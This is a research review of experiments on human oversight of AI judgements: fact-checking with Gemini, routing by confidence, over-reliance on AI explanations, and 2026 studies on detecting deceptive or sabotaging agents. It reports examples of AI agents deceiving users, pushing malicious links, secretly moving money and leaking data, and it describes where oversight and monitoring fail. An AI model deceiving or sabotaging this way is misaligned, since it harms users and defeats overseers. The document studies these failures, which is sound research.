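The models in all three experiments are now very old. Newer models would probably write better research questions, which might make the guidance useful. But they can also answer more questions correctly, which leaves fewer that an ordinary person can answer and the model can't, and they may contradict themselves less often. It is hard to say whether the same experiments would give better or worse results today.

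Questions with two possible answers are also unlike most work that overseers would have to judge. Anyone who finds that the model's answer to such a question is wrong immediately knows the right one. A long report or a computer program can be wrong in many places, and finding one error doesn't show how to fix it or whether there are others. Most of the participants were not experts in the subjects, and experts might be much better at spotting false claims. Recchia and colleagues say that their results apply to the simple methods they tried and reveal little about the prospects of scalable oversight in general.

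The second experiment had no randomly assigned unaided group, which is its most serious limitation for judging whether assistance makes people worse on the cases where it fails. The freelancers' first estimates are a poor substitute because they made them before doing any research. When a freelancer accepted one of GPT-4's wrong answers after 20 minutes online, we can't tell whether the same person would have got the question right by researching it alone.

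## Fact-checkers given nine versions of an AI assistant

In an experiment at Google DeepMind, Jain and colleagues compared people who had AI help with people who worked alone. Both groups came from the same pool of workers and judged the same material, a comparison that Recchia's second experiment lacked. Jain and colleagues also varied how much of the AI's work people could see, which helps to identify the parts that mislead them.

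Workers recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, judged whether sentences were factually accurate and could search the web while doing so. The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. One example, from an answer about why some lakes are green, is a claim that phosphorus and nitrogen fertilise algae. The correct labels came from a majority vote of three raters trained in fact-checking. This is a form of sandwiching because the workers were weaker fact-checkers than the AI and the AI was weaker than experts, as Bridgers explained in *Scalable Oversight* (2024), a talk about the project.

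### How the AI checks a sentence

The AI fact-checker is a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, that the researchers trained on demonstrations written by people. It is therefore closely related to the chatbot whose answers it judges. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each one and selects quotations from the results. It then explains what the quotations imply about each claim and gives a verdict on the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim does. As in the court-filing tool, software checks that each quotation appears in the source.

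The AI's answer is its most common verdict over repeated runs, and its confidence is the share of runs that gave that verdict. The AI ran 50 times on each sentence, but only runs that passed the format checks counted, about 33 per sentence on average. If 24 of 33 runs called a sentence accurate, the AI's answer would be "accurate" with 73% confidence. Confidence can't fall below 50% because there are only two verdicts. The confidence scores were fairly well calibrated, meaning the AI was right more often when its confidence was higher.

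The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. In the first wave of the experiment, 475 people judged them without help and were individually right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote of the five or six people who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. On average, using the AI alone would therefore give more accurate labels than using unaided people, even with majority voting.

### Sending the uncertain sentences to people

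On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the order reversed. The AI was right on 60.5% of them and the human majority on 71.3%. Jain and colleagues therefore tried routing. If the AI's confidence was above 62%, they accepted its verdict. Otherwise they used the majority vote of the human raters. The result follows from simple arithmetic:

$$
\text{gain over the AI} = \text{share sent to people} \times (\text{people's accuracy} - \text{AI's accuracy on that share})
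$$

People received 14.6% of the sentences and were 10.8 percentage points more accurate on them, which raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. That is about 30 more correct labels, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.012).

If the threshold is too low, people see few of the sentences on which they could improve on the AI, and if it is too high, they start replacing correct AI verdicts with wrong ones. A range of thresholds below 74% did better than the AI alone, and the researchers chose 62% because it was among the best. They chose it using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so 89.3% is probably a little too high.

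Other researchers have set the threshold in advance. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, accepted the confident verdicts of an AI judge that was faster and much cheaper than GPT-6, and sent the rest to GPT-6. On 1,610 new pairs of answers, this method was 0.9 points more accurate than using GPT-6 for everything, and in a later test on two new kinds of work it was exactly as accurate. So a threshold set in advance can work, although here the uncertain cases went to another AI instead of to people.

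A more serious limit is that routing can't fix the AI's confident errors, which made up slightly more than half of all errors here. Even if people had judged all 280 sentences routed to them perfectly, overall accuracy would have reached only 93.5%.

Confident errors seem to be common in newer models too. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, asked GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions, repeated each one in altered forms and measured how consistent the answers were. Of the wrong answers, 60% scored at least 0.8 for consistency on a scale from 0 to 1. Accepting only perfectly consistent answers would still have let through more than half of the errors. Checking one model against the other would not have solved the problem either, because both were consistently wrong on the same questions about 3.5 times as often as chance would predict.

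Routing therefore depends on the AI's confidence being informative, and some models' confidence isn't. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed a measure much like Jain's, the level of agreement among 50 answers to the same question. On graduate-level science questions, the older model GPT-4.1 agreed with itself at least 80% of the time in 77% of trials, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those trials. Routing has also helped much less on other tasks, adding only 0.4 points in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*.

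People may also judge a case differently when they know that an AI has passed it to them. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), which used data from wildlife conservation, people became significantly more accurate when they learned that the AI had deferred to them but did not see its prediction. By contrast, clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) made more false-negative errors when they learned that the AI had abstained, although withholding its unreliable predictions partly protected them from its mistakes. Some of them may have taken the abstention as reassurance, much as mammogram readers seem to have done with missing prompts. Jain and colleagues did not test different ways of telling people about the routing.

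### Nine ways to show the AI's work

The second wave tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences that were difficult for it. The AI was less accurate than people on these sentences, so it was not obvious that it could help. The researchers divided workers into ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked alone, and the other nine each saw a different version of the AI's output. All nine versions carried warnings that the information could be misleading.

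The simplest version showed only the search results. Another added quotations the AI had selected as evidence. Six more used different combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, and the reasoning always came with the evidence. The ninth was in effect a very short debate, with two complete outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

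The table covers the 280 low-confidence sentences, of which the AI had judged about 169 correctly and 111 wrongly. It gives the accuracy of individuals rather than majority votes. "Higher" and "lower" mean a statistically significant difference from people working alone.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
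| Search results | no significant change | no significant change |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% (higher) | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Evidence and reasoning, no verdict (two versions) | higher | no significant change |
| Verdict alone | higher | no significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | higher | about 53% (lower) |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% (higher) | about 45% (lower) |
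| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% (higher) | about 46% (lower) |
| Two opposed outputs | no significant change | no significant change |

The three figures marked "about" are rough estimates from the study's overall accuracies and regression results, and could be off by a few points.

People who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong. The gain raised their overall accuracy by about nine points, and the loss lowered it by more than six. They scored 69.8% overall, compared with 67.3% for people working alone, and the difference was not significant.

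On a more ordinary mix of sentences, the same display could look best. If people had the accuracies in the table but the AI was right 87.7% of the time, as it was on the full set, they would score about 81% with the evidence, reasoning and verdict, and about 77% with evidence alone. This is only an illustration, because people's accuracy would probably differ on sentences where the AI was more confident.

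Showing the confidence score did not prevent the harm, even though the score was low for all 280 sentences. People may not have known what to do with a score of, say, 60%. Such a score is a reason to check the verdict carefully, but it also means the verdict is more likely to be right than wrong.

Jain and colleagues conclude that people over-rely on a verdict when it comes with reasoning or a confidence score, but not when it appears alone. The distinction is less clear in the results. The estimated loss for the verdict with confidence (−0.356 on the regression's scale) narrowly met the usual threshold for significance. The largest estimated loss among the verdict-only display and the two displays with reasoning but no verdict was almost the same (−0.343), but narrowly missed the threshold. The evidence is much firmer that a verdict and a full explanation together mislead people (p < 0.001).

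### How good is the result for evidence alone?

Only the display of search results with selected quotations significantly raised overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. It helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong. The AI did some of the searching and picked out passages worth reading, but people had to reach their own verdict. The AI's choice of passages seems to have mattered, because people who saw only the unsorted search results did no better than people working alone.

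This also makes it unlikely that people improved just by spending longer on each sentence. Every display made people slower, and showing only the search results slowed them the most.

The gain is less certain than its p-value of 0.023 suggests, because the researchers compared nine displays with the unaided group. With that many comparisons, the chance that at least one will look significant by luck is much higher than 5%. A partial repeat of the experiment gave a weaker result. New groups could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they judged at least 80% of their sentences correctly. People shown evidence scored 72.4% and people working alone scored 68.9%, not a significant difference.

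The finding of "no significant harm" also doesn't rule out some harm. Judging by the uncertainty in the study's similar comparisons, the effect of evidence when the AI was wrong could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about six points to a gain of about ten. The groups with a bonus showed no significant loss either, which is reassuring.

The bonus raised the accuracy of people working alone from 61.4% to 67.1% on sentences the AI got wrong. But people who also saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict were still right on only roughly 40% of those sentences, by the regression's estimate. More effort evidently helped people find the truth by themselves but didn't help them resist a wrong explanation, so laziness is unlikely to be the whole reason they followed it.

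### Evidence and explanations in other experiments

An earlier experiment found much the same pattern. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge claims that others had written to mislead. Some received Wikipedia passages, some an explanation from ChatGPT that included its verdict, and some both. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time.

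| Help | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall accuracy was almost identical with passages (73%) and with an explanation (74%), but people who read explanations finished in less than half the time. People who had both (fourth row of the table) took slightly longer than people who had only the passages, so they probably read the passages, yet they did worse than that group when ChatGPT was wrong. Each group had only 16 people, but together with Jain's results, this suggests that evidence protects people less when it comes with a persuasive verdict.

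Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, studied people checking details that an AI had supposedly extracted from science news articles. They gave 162 people either the full article, three relevant paragraphs from it or an AI explanation, and made about 30% of the details wrong. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But each group's accuracy and the share of details it accepted imply that people caught about 74% of the errors with the full article, 81% with the paragraphs and only 40% with the explanation.

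In that experiment, people given only the three paragraphs of evidence accepted about 84% of the correct details, compared with 91% for people given the article and 98% for those given an explanation. They may have rejected some details because the paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm them. The comparison was also unfair to the explanations. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and say whether it was correct, but the researchers had told that AI to justify the answer. Someone who believed the instructions had good reason to trust the explanation.

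One recent experiment found no such harm from explanations. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdict on each of eight claims, along with its confidence and two documents they could open with a click. Some people also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. People relied on the AI's wrong verdicts 39% of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 32% with an explanation of the AI's uncertainty and 36% with neither, but these differences were not statistically significant. Most people (64%) opened both documents for every claim.

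This is good evidence that explanations don't always make over-reliance worse, at least when people can easily check the sources. But everyone in the experiment saw the AI's verdict and confidence, a combination that was already harmful in Jain's experiment. Without a group that saw no verdict, the study can't show how much harm the verdict itself did. Participants could also easily avoid a mistake by choosing to "do more research" instead of accepting the AI's verdict, without having to do the research. People who saw explanations were also less thorough, with only 55–57% opening all the documents, compared with 83% of those who saw no explanation.

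### When the raters have had practice

Jain and colleagues got their best result by combining routing with evidence. They ran the evidence display again with 264 people, so that each sentence would have enough ratings for a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 low-confidence sentences, which raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%. This was significantly higher than the 89.3% they got by routing sentences to people without help (p = 0.001).

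The comparison somewhat favours the people with evidence, because many of them were practised. Anyone who had taken part earlier could join the new run, while the people without help had done the task in the first wave. In a third wave, practised people without help brought the system to 90.3%, even though fewer of them rated each sentence. As much as half of the two-point improvement may therefore have come from practice rather than from the evidence.

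In the third wave, practised workers judged sentences alone or with one of three displays, which tested this more directly. Individuals working alone were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system when the human majority decided the 280 low-confidence sentences.

| Who judged the low-confidence sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
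|---|---|
| The AI | 87.7% |
| Practised people alone | 90.3% |
| With search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| With evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| With evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

Evidence no longer gave a significant benefit. The fullest display, which included the AI's confidence, significantly lowered individual accuracy on the low-confidence sentences, from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). Raters still did better than the AI alone with every version, so an organisation that compared its system only with the AI would not notice that the display was making its raters less accurate.

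Practice raised unaided accuracy on these sentences by almost seven points between the second and third waves. People with the fullest display had scored roughly 69% in the second wave, by the estimates above, so their accuracy hardly changed. The display may have kept practised people from using what they had learned. That would fit the mammogram trial, where prompts seemed to hurt the best readers.

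The researchers did not randomly assign people to practise, so the improvement may have other causes, such as less able workers dropping out between waves. Some workers had practised on other teams' fact-checking tasks, and some had used AI help in earlier waves, so the study can't show which kind of practice made them better.

Other studies have had mixed results on whether people learn anything from working with an AI. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023), raters looked for problems in AI answers about climate change. Raters who had used an AI assistant in earlier studies found more problems than those who had never had one, even after the assistant was taken away.

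In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people spent a month discussing real and fake news items with a chatbot. The chatbot made people more accurate about the items they discussed, but when they judged new items alone after each session, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start. This may not be a lasting loss of skill, because tests that people took before talking to the chatbot showed no significant change. The chatbot also argued for a particular answer, whereas an assistant that only supplies evidence leaves more of the reasoning to the person.

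### Sound evidence behind a wrong verdict

Jain and colleagues count the AI as wrong whenever its final verdict is wrong, even if it found good evidence and misread it. For example, an AI might quote a source that gives the correct date of a battle, then wrongly conclude that the source contradicts the sentence. Someone who sees only the quotation could easily get the right answer. This may be why showing evidence did no detectable harm on the sentences the AI got wrong. The researchers acknowledge that they did not check whether the evidence was sound.

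The result therefore supports evidence-only help less strongly when the search has failed. Si and colleagues partly tested this. For 18.5% of their claims, the ten passages did not contain everything needed to reach the correct answer, and people who relied on the passages were much less accurate on those claims. An AI that deliberately selected misleading quotations would be an even harder test. Jain's test was stricter than it might seem in one respect, though, because the quotations came from a run in which the AI had reached its final verdict. When that verdict was wrong, people saw the evidence that had misled the AI.

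The correct answers are also least certain on the difficult sentences, which matter most here, because the three trained people who labelled each sentence probably made more mistakes on those. If they made the same kinds of mistakes as the online workers, the study would overstate how much better people were than the AI on the low-confidence sentences.

The workers were not professional fact-checkers, and the study tested only one task, in which anyone could search the web for an independent source. Many of the outputs people will need to oversee, such as a plan for an experiment or a long computer program, can't be verified by quoting a web page. An assistant could still point to the relevant lines of the program, but a person would have to understand them to judge whether they contained a mistake.

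## Two 2026 studies of assisted judgement on safety tasks

Jain and colleagues' raters could usually check a sentence by searching the web, but it is harder to check whether an AI system has been lying or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Two later studies tested AI assistance on questions like these, mixed with more ordinary ones about facts, reading and logic. Rishub Jain, first author on the fact-checking study, directed both, so the three studies don't come from independent groups.

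In May 2026, Xu and colleagues found that people with AI help did no worse than people without it on questions the model got wrong. In October, however, Shi and colleagues found that people with AI help did much worse on such questions.

### Two suggested answers

Xu and colleagues drew 1,886 questions from nine datasets. Some asked about graduate-level science or long stories, and others showed a conversation and asked whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. The researchers collected answers from 420 online raters and from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. On the 952 questions they kept for testing, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the raters' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time.

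They then picked questions where GPT-5-mini's confidence was low and gave them to new raters, who had AI help. In one version, the rater saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The table shows how individual raters did on the 122 low-confidence test questions.

| | Questions | Unaided | With two suggestions | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points (5.8 to 29.0) |
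| Model wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points (−2.2 to 12.7) |
| All | 122 | 28.4% | 38.3% | +9.9 points |

The model alone scored 37.7%, so the suggestions brought people up to roughly its level. The gain was statistically significant only on questions the model got right. The gain on questions it got wrong could easily be chance, although it accounts for about a third of the overall improvement because the model got most questions wrong. With majority votes instead of individual answers, the overall gain was much smaller, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

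When the model was wrong, raters adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. Raters who did so were right 22% of the time, presumably because the second suggestion was sometimes correct when the first was not. Raters who rejected the suggestions were right 28.9% of the time. Unaided raters got four in five of the same questions wrong, so most of the bad suggestions replaced answers that would have been wrong too.

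People may also follow bad advice because they never find out it was bad. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with a chatbot that always argued for the wrong answer. It persuaded people 48% of the time when they received no feedback, but those who learned the correct answer after each conversation trusted it only 21% of the time.

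Although Xu's study found no net loss, assistance also led to worse answers on some questions. Among the low-confidence questions, the researchers found 15 where both suggestions were wrong and the majority answer changed from right without help to wrong with it. Many of these questions were tedious, such as long logical expressions that a careful person could work through, and having a suggested answer seems to have discouraged raters from doing so. On 18 others, the majority was right even though both suggestions were wrong. Suggestions helped most when they were easy to check, for example when they gave the rater something specific to look for in a long story.

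### How the question of deceit disappeared

Xu and colleagues also tried *subtask delegation*, in which the model splits a question into parts and a person helps with some of them. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts and gave each part an answer and a confidence score. If the score was below 0.8, the rater had to answer that part. Otherwise the model's answer stood unless the rater changed it. The model then combined the answers into a final one.

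Delegation worked fairly well when the parts were separate facts that a person could look up. On 20 factual questions, the majority answer was right on 11 with delegation, compared with 9 for unaided people and 6 for the model. It failed on 12 graduate-level science questions, where delegation got 1 right and unaided people got 6.

Of the 17 deception questions among the low-confidence test questions, it got none right. Unaided majorities got nine right, and the model alone got 14 right.

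In one conversation, an AI tutor gave gardening advice while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split this into ten questions, including some about removing weeds and keeping cats away, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another case, an AI agent had secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model produced 14 questions about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. It was confident about all 14, so it requested no input from the rater.

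The model had divided up the topic of the conversation instead of the question about it. Every part could then be answered correctly without helping anyone notice the deception. The confidence threshold made this worse, because questions about weeds don't go to a person when the model can answer them with high confidence.

A score of zero on 17 yes-or-no questions is far worse than guessing. This suggests that the method's answers did not address the question, rather than that people had become bad at spotting deceit. The model wrote the final answers, so the result is weak evidence about the raters' own judgement.

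The method's failure on the deception datasets is unfortunate, because people had a lot to contribute there. These datasets made up 19% of the test questions but a third of those that only people got right. People noticed social manipulation, such as a chatbot working towards getting a researcher's email address, while the model was better at spotting suspicious links and code. The model's confidence on these datasets was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

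Shi and colleagues later switched to Google's Gemini 3 Flash and required the model to explain how each part was relevant to the overall question. On 106 transcripts of AI agents that might be carrying out secret sabotage, people were right about 61% of the time without help and 72% with the new version. Gemini alone also scored 72%. The complete failure can therefore be avoided, but there is no sign that people using the model's help did better than the model alone.

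### Opportunity and risk

Shi and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions. Three people answered each question without help, three with subtask delegation from Gemini, and three after seeing up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model. The candidate answers appeared in random order, with short explanations but without the model's confidence. In the results below, the human verdict is the most common of the three human answers unless stated otherwise.

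The researchers use two quantities to compare people with a model. *Opportunity* is the share of all questions that people get right and the model gets wrong. *Risk* is the share that people get wrong and the model gets right.

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{opportunity} &= P(\text{people right and model wrong}) \\
\text{risk} &= P(\text{people wrong and model right})
\end{aligned}
$$

A perfect referee between the people and the model would beat the model by the opportunity and beat the people by the risk. Its advantage over the better of the two is therefore the smaller of these amounts. For unaided people and Sonnet, the opportunity was 12.7% and the risk was 15.5%. For unaided people and Gemini, the opportunity was 13.2% and the risk was 14.2%.

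These large opportunities partly reflect how the researchers chose their questions. They looked for datasets on which a model scored below 70%, because combining people with a model that is nearly always right gains little. They examined more than forty, and the most common reason for rejecting one was that the model already did too well. The suite therefore shows what people can add on tasks where models still struggle, but it doesn't measure how often they could add something in everyday use.

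### Fewer corrections behind a steady average

People scored 62.5% without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with delegation. AI help made little difference overall, but the results look very different when split by whether the model was right.

| | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Delegation (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the model got wrong | 34.7% | 36.6% |
| People right on those, unaided | 36.7% | 36.2% |
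| People right on those, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Change where the model was wrong | −16.1 points | −14.4 points |
| Change where the model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

To get the overall change, each of the last two rows has to be multiplied by its share of the questions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{candidate answers:}\quad & 0.347 \times (-16.1) + 0.653 \times 7.3 = -5.6 + 4.8 = -0.8 \\
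\text{delegation:}\quad & 0.366 \times (-14.4) + 0.634 \times 11.5 = -5.3 + 7.3 = +2.0
\end{aligned}
$$

With candidate answers, people corrected about 220 fewer of Sonnet's errors and correctly answered about 190 more of the questions Sonnet got right. The opportunity fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%. With delegation, it fell from 13.2% to about 8.0%, even though people's overall accuracy rose.

The loss remained when the researchers used individual answers instead of majority votes and weighted each dataset equally so that a few large ones didn't dominate. On cases where the model was wrong, accuracy fell by 12.6 points with candidate answers (95% interval 9.3 to 15.8) and by 10.8 points with delegation (8.0 to 13.7).

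*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also recommends reporting people's responses to right and wrong AI outputs separately. In one of its experiments, adding an explanation to the AI's prediction made people more confident but no more accurate.

### Why hiding the model's preference did not help

Shi and colleagues shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence to stop raters from simply picking the model's top candidate, but this didn't work. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on Liar's Bench, where they judged whether an AI's message was deceptive, and 16% of the time on Attune, where they judged which of two replies a user preferred.

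The explanations may have revealed the preference. In one Liar's Bench conversation, an AI assumed that a user was male when it said the user was statistically less likely to have an eating disorder. It then claimed to have no information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters called this deceptive. Sonnet explained firmly why the second message was truthful, but it introduced the correct reading, that the message was deceptive, with "one could argue". Two of the three raters who saw these explanations chose the wrong answer.

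Raters sometimes followed the model despite their doubts. In another conversation, a trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips and then mentioned the tips in its report to a manager. The answer key labels the report honest because it disclosed the tips. Unaided raters agreed, with confidence of 50% to 75%. All three raters who saw Sonnet's candidates called the report deceptive, with confidence of only 25% to 50%.

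Raters had even less to do under delegation. On CulturalBench, a set of questions about customs around the world, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. On an Attune question, one part was to decide which reply was better overall, and Gemini had already answered it. Raters were mostly reviewing a finished argument, much like Jain's raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict.

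Delegation could also mislead people when the model's own answer was right. Gemini correctly identified a Danish film director from clues about birth years, but the three raters saw only its answers to parts of the question. Each rater started from a different wrong answer and ended up with a different wrong director.

### Which tasks gained and which lost

The effects varied a great deal between tasks. The table gives accuracy on the 3,163 questions the researchers kept for testing.

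| Task | Questions | Unaided | Candidate answers | Delegation | Sonnet alone | Gemini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural knowledge (CulturalBench) | 1,227 | 71% | 72% | 73% | 73% | 67% |
| Should a robot carry out a task? (SafeAgent) | 511 | 85% | 83% | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| Which reply did the user prefer? (Attune) | 412 | 46% | 50% | 45% | 53% | 49% |
| Is an AI's message deceptive? (Liar's Bench) | 371 | 47% | 42% | 48% | 47% | 43% |
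| Facts that need a search (FACTS) | 240 | 80% | 53% | 77% | 81% | 89% |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBEH-Safety) | 238 | 40% | 42% | 48% | 49% | 47% |
| Is an agent sabotaging its task? (SHADE-Arena) | 106 | 61% | 66% | 72% | 69% | 72% |
| When should groups be treated differently? (Diff-Aware) | 58 | 38% | 69% | 72% | 84% | 72% |

Assistance clearly helped on Diff-Aware, whose questions come from legislation and medical sources. Unaided people were wrong more than half the time, the models were usually right, and following the models raised people's accuracy by more than 30 points.

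The largest loss, on FACTS, has a less worrying explanation. Sonnet could search the web when the researchers measured its accuracy, but not when it wrote suggestions for raters. Unaided people got 80% of these questions right, presumably by searching. They may have searched less when shown three candidate answers, often from a model that couldn't search. Across the full set of questions, people gave about 79 fewer correct answers on FACTS when they saw candidate answers, which is more than the entire overall decline. With FACTS excluded, candidate answers would have raised accuracy by about 1.3 points.

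The same mismatch affected CulturalBench and applied to Gemini too. Together, the two datasets contain 39% of all the questions. The mismatch complicates the main result because Shi and colleagues sorted questions by whether the model's own answer was right, not by whether the advice on the rater's screen was. A rater could have seen bad advice on a question counted as one the model got right. This mixing would normally make the two groups of questions look more alike, so it could have hidden some of the harm. But an assistant also gives worse advice without search, which could have increased the harm.

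### Were the groups of raters comparable?

Shi and colleagues call their comparisons observational, which is the study's most important limitation. They collected data for the three conditions in separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records don't establish that they assigned participants to conditions at random. Differences between the participants in each condition could therefore explain some of the differences in accuracy.

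Differences in rater ability are less likely to explain the overall pattern, because a weaker group should do worse whether the model is right or wrong. The people with AI help did worse where the model was wrong but better where it was right, as one would expect if the help pulled their answers towards the model's. Jain's experiment found the same pattern when people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict.

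The study's appendices also describe two data errors that the researchers found and corrected. The unaided group had included some answers from before they built their rating website, which gave it about seven votes per question on FACTS instead of three. Larger groups vote more accurately, so the extra votes reversed the apparent effect of assistance. On CulturalBench, their software had discarded 25.8% of unaided answers because people had formatted them differently, but almost none from people using delegation. Both corrections seem right, but errors like these could easily reverse the conclusion of such a study.

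Some of the answer keys are doubtful too. The Attune questions leave out earlier parts of the conversation. In one case, Sonnet and Gemini both faulted a reply for mentioning a film that the user had apparently brought up earlier, and raters who saw this criticism rejected the reply, with no way of knowing that the mention made sense. In a SHADE-Arena transcript where raters seemed to have trusted the model's warning too much, the researchers found that the warning was correct and the agent had leaked data. The key seems to record whether the sabotage succeeded, so a rater who correctly noticed a failed attempt would be marked wrong.

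### Unsafe plans for household robots

The robot tasks avoid the search problem and come closest to the job of a safety overseer. They are from *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024), which gave AI agents instructions to carry out in a simulated home. Its 600 "detailed" tasks name specific objects and actions, such as breaking a vase. Half are hazardous, and the other half are safe tasks of similar length. The most cautious of the nine agents tested refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks, so somebody else would have to catch the rest.

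Unaided people failed to refuse 10.3% of the detailed unsafe plans in Shi's study. That share rose to 18.8% with candidate answers and 15.1% with delegation. People also became better at approving safe plans, so overall accuracy hardly changed, as the table above shows. Help seems to have made them more willing to let the robot go ahead. Whether that is better overall depends on how much worse a dangerous action is than a needless refusal.

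Sonnet was a poor adviser for this job. On tasks of this kind, unaided people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet would have accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. Its strength was approving safe tasks that people wrongly refused. The difference was smaller with Gemini, which missed 20 unsafe tasks that people caught and caught eight that people missed.

The comparison between groups is also weakest here. Only 11 people made the unaided judgements on the robot tasks, compared with 21 for candidate answers and 43 for delegation. With three judgements on each of 640 tasks, the unaided raters averaged about 175 each and those using delegation about 45. The unaided group might have done better because it included a few very careful people by chance, or because its members had much more practice.

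### People as a more independent check

In Shi's data, unaided people would have been a better check on a model than a second model, even though they were a little less accurate than the models. The correlation between Sonnet's and Gemini's results was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and either model, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 would mean that they got exactly the same questions right. A perfect referee could have scored 74.9% by choosing between the two models' answers, and 78.1% to 79.1% by choosing between one model's answers and those of unaided people.

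People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, even though they were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall. On every dataset, they also correctly answered some questions that both models got wrong.

Like mammogram readers and CAD software, though, people and models made many of the same errors. If people's errors had been independent of Sonnet's, the opportunity would have been 21.7% (62.5% of 34.7%) instead of 12.7%.

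AI help increased the overlap between people and their assistants. Based on the published rates, the correlation between people and Sonnet is about 0.39 without help and 0.62 with candidate answers. For Gemini, it rises from about 0.41 to 0.68 with delegation. By this rough calculation, people with AI help were about as similar to their assistant as the two models were to each other, so they had lost most of their advantage as an independent check.

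Other research suggests that models will become less useful for checking each other as they improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as capability rises. In forecasting, the errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77, according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. (Forecasting errors are matters of degree, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Shi's.)

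Independence is valuable only if people are also right reasonably often. In Xu's study, where the model was 19 points more accurate than the human majority, the opportunity was 8.9%. The opportunity can never exceed the model's error rate, so it will shrink as models improve, even if people remain just as independent.

The opportunity for people to improve on a model's judgements may also lie in correcting false alarms rather than in catching dangerous behaviour. In the insider-trading conversations from Liar's Bench, people correctly cleared 31 honest reports that Sonnet had called deceptive. But they caught no deceptive report that Sonnet missed, and Sonnet caught four that they missed.

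### Most of the available gain went unclaimed

Achieving this gain requires knowing when to trust the people. Shi and colleagues tested routing questions by confidence, the approach that had added 1.6 points in Jain's study, across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-model pairing. Even when they chose the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, routing scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the human or the model alone.

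Routing did slightly better across all the test questions. Combining Sonnet with unaided people raised accuracy from 67.0% to 68.0%, a small but significant gain. Perfect routing would have reached 79.1%.

Confidence was too weak a guide to which answers were right. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time. The figure was 68% for Gemini and 64% for agreement among the human raters, where chance would be 50%. This leaves many confident errors. On 39 unsafe robot tasks that people had judged correctly, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so a rule that compared how consistent each side was kept Sonnet's answer. One rule fitted to the training data always chose Gemini's answer, so it missed all 418 corrections that people could have made.

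The researchers also tried routing by the type of question. They took patterns from Xu's study, such as people's skill at noticing social manipulation, and gave them to GPT-5.4-mini as instructions for deciding who should answer. On average, this did no better than using the model alone. It improved results on Liar's Bench but worsened them on CulturalBench, so the patterns don't seem to carry over reliably between sets of tasks.

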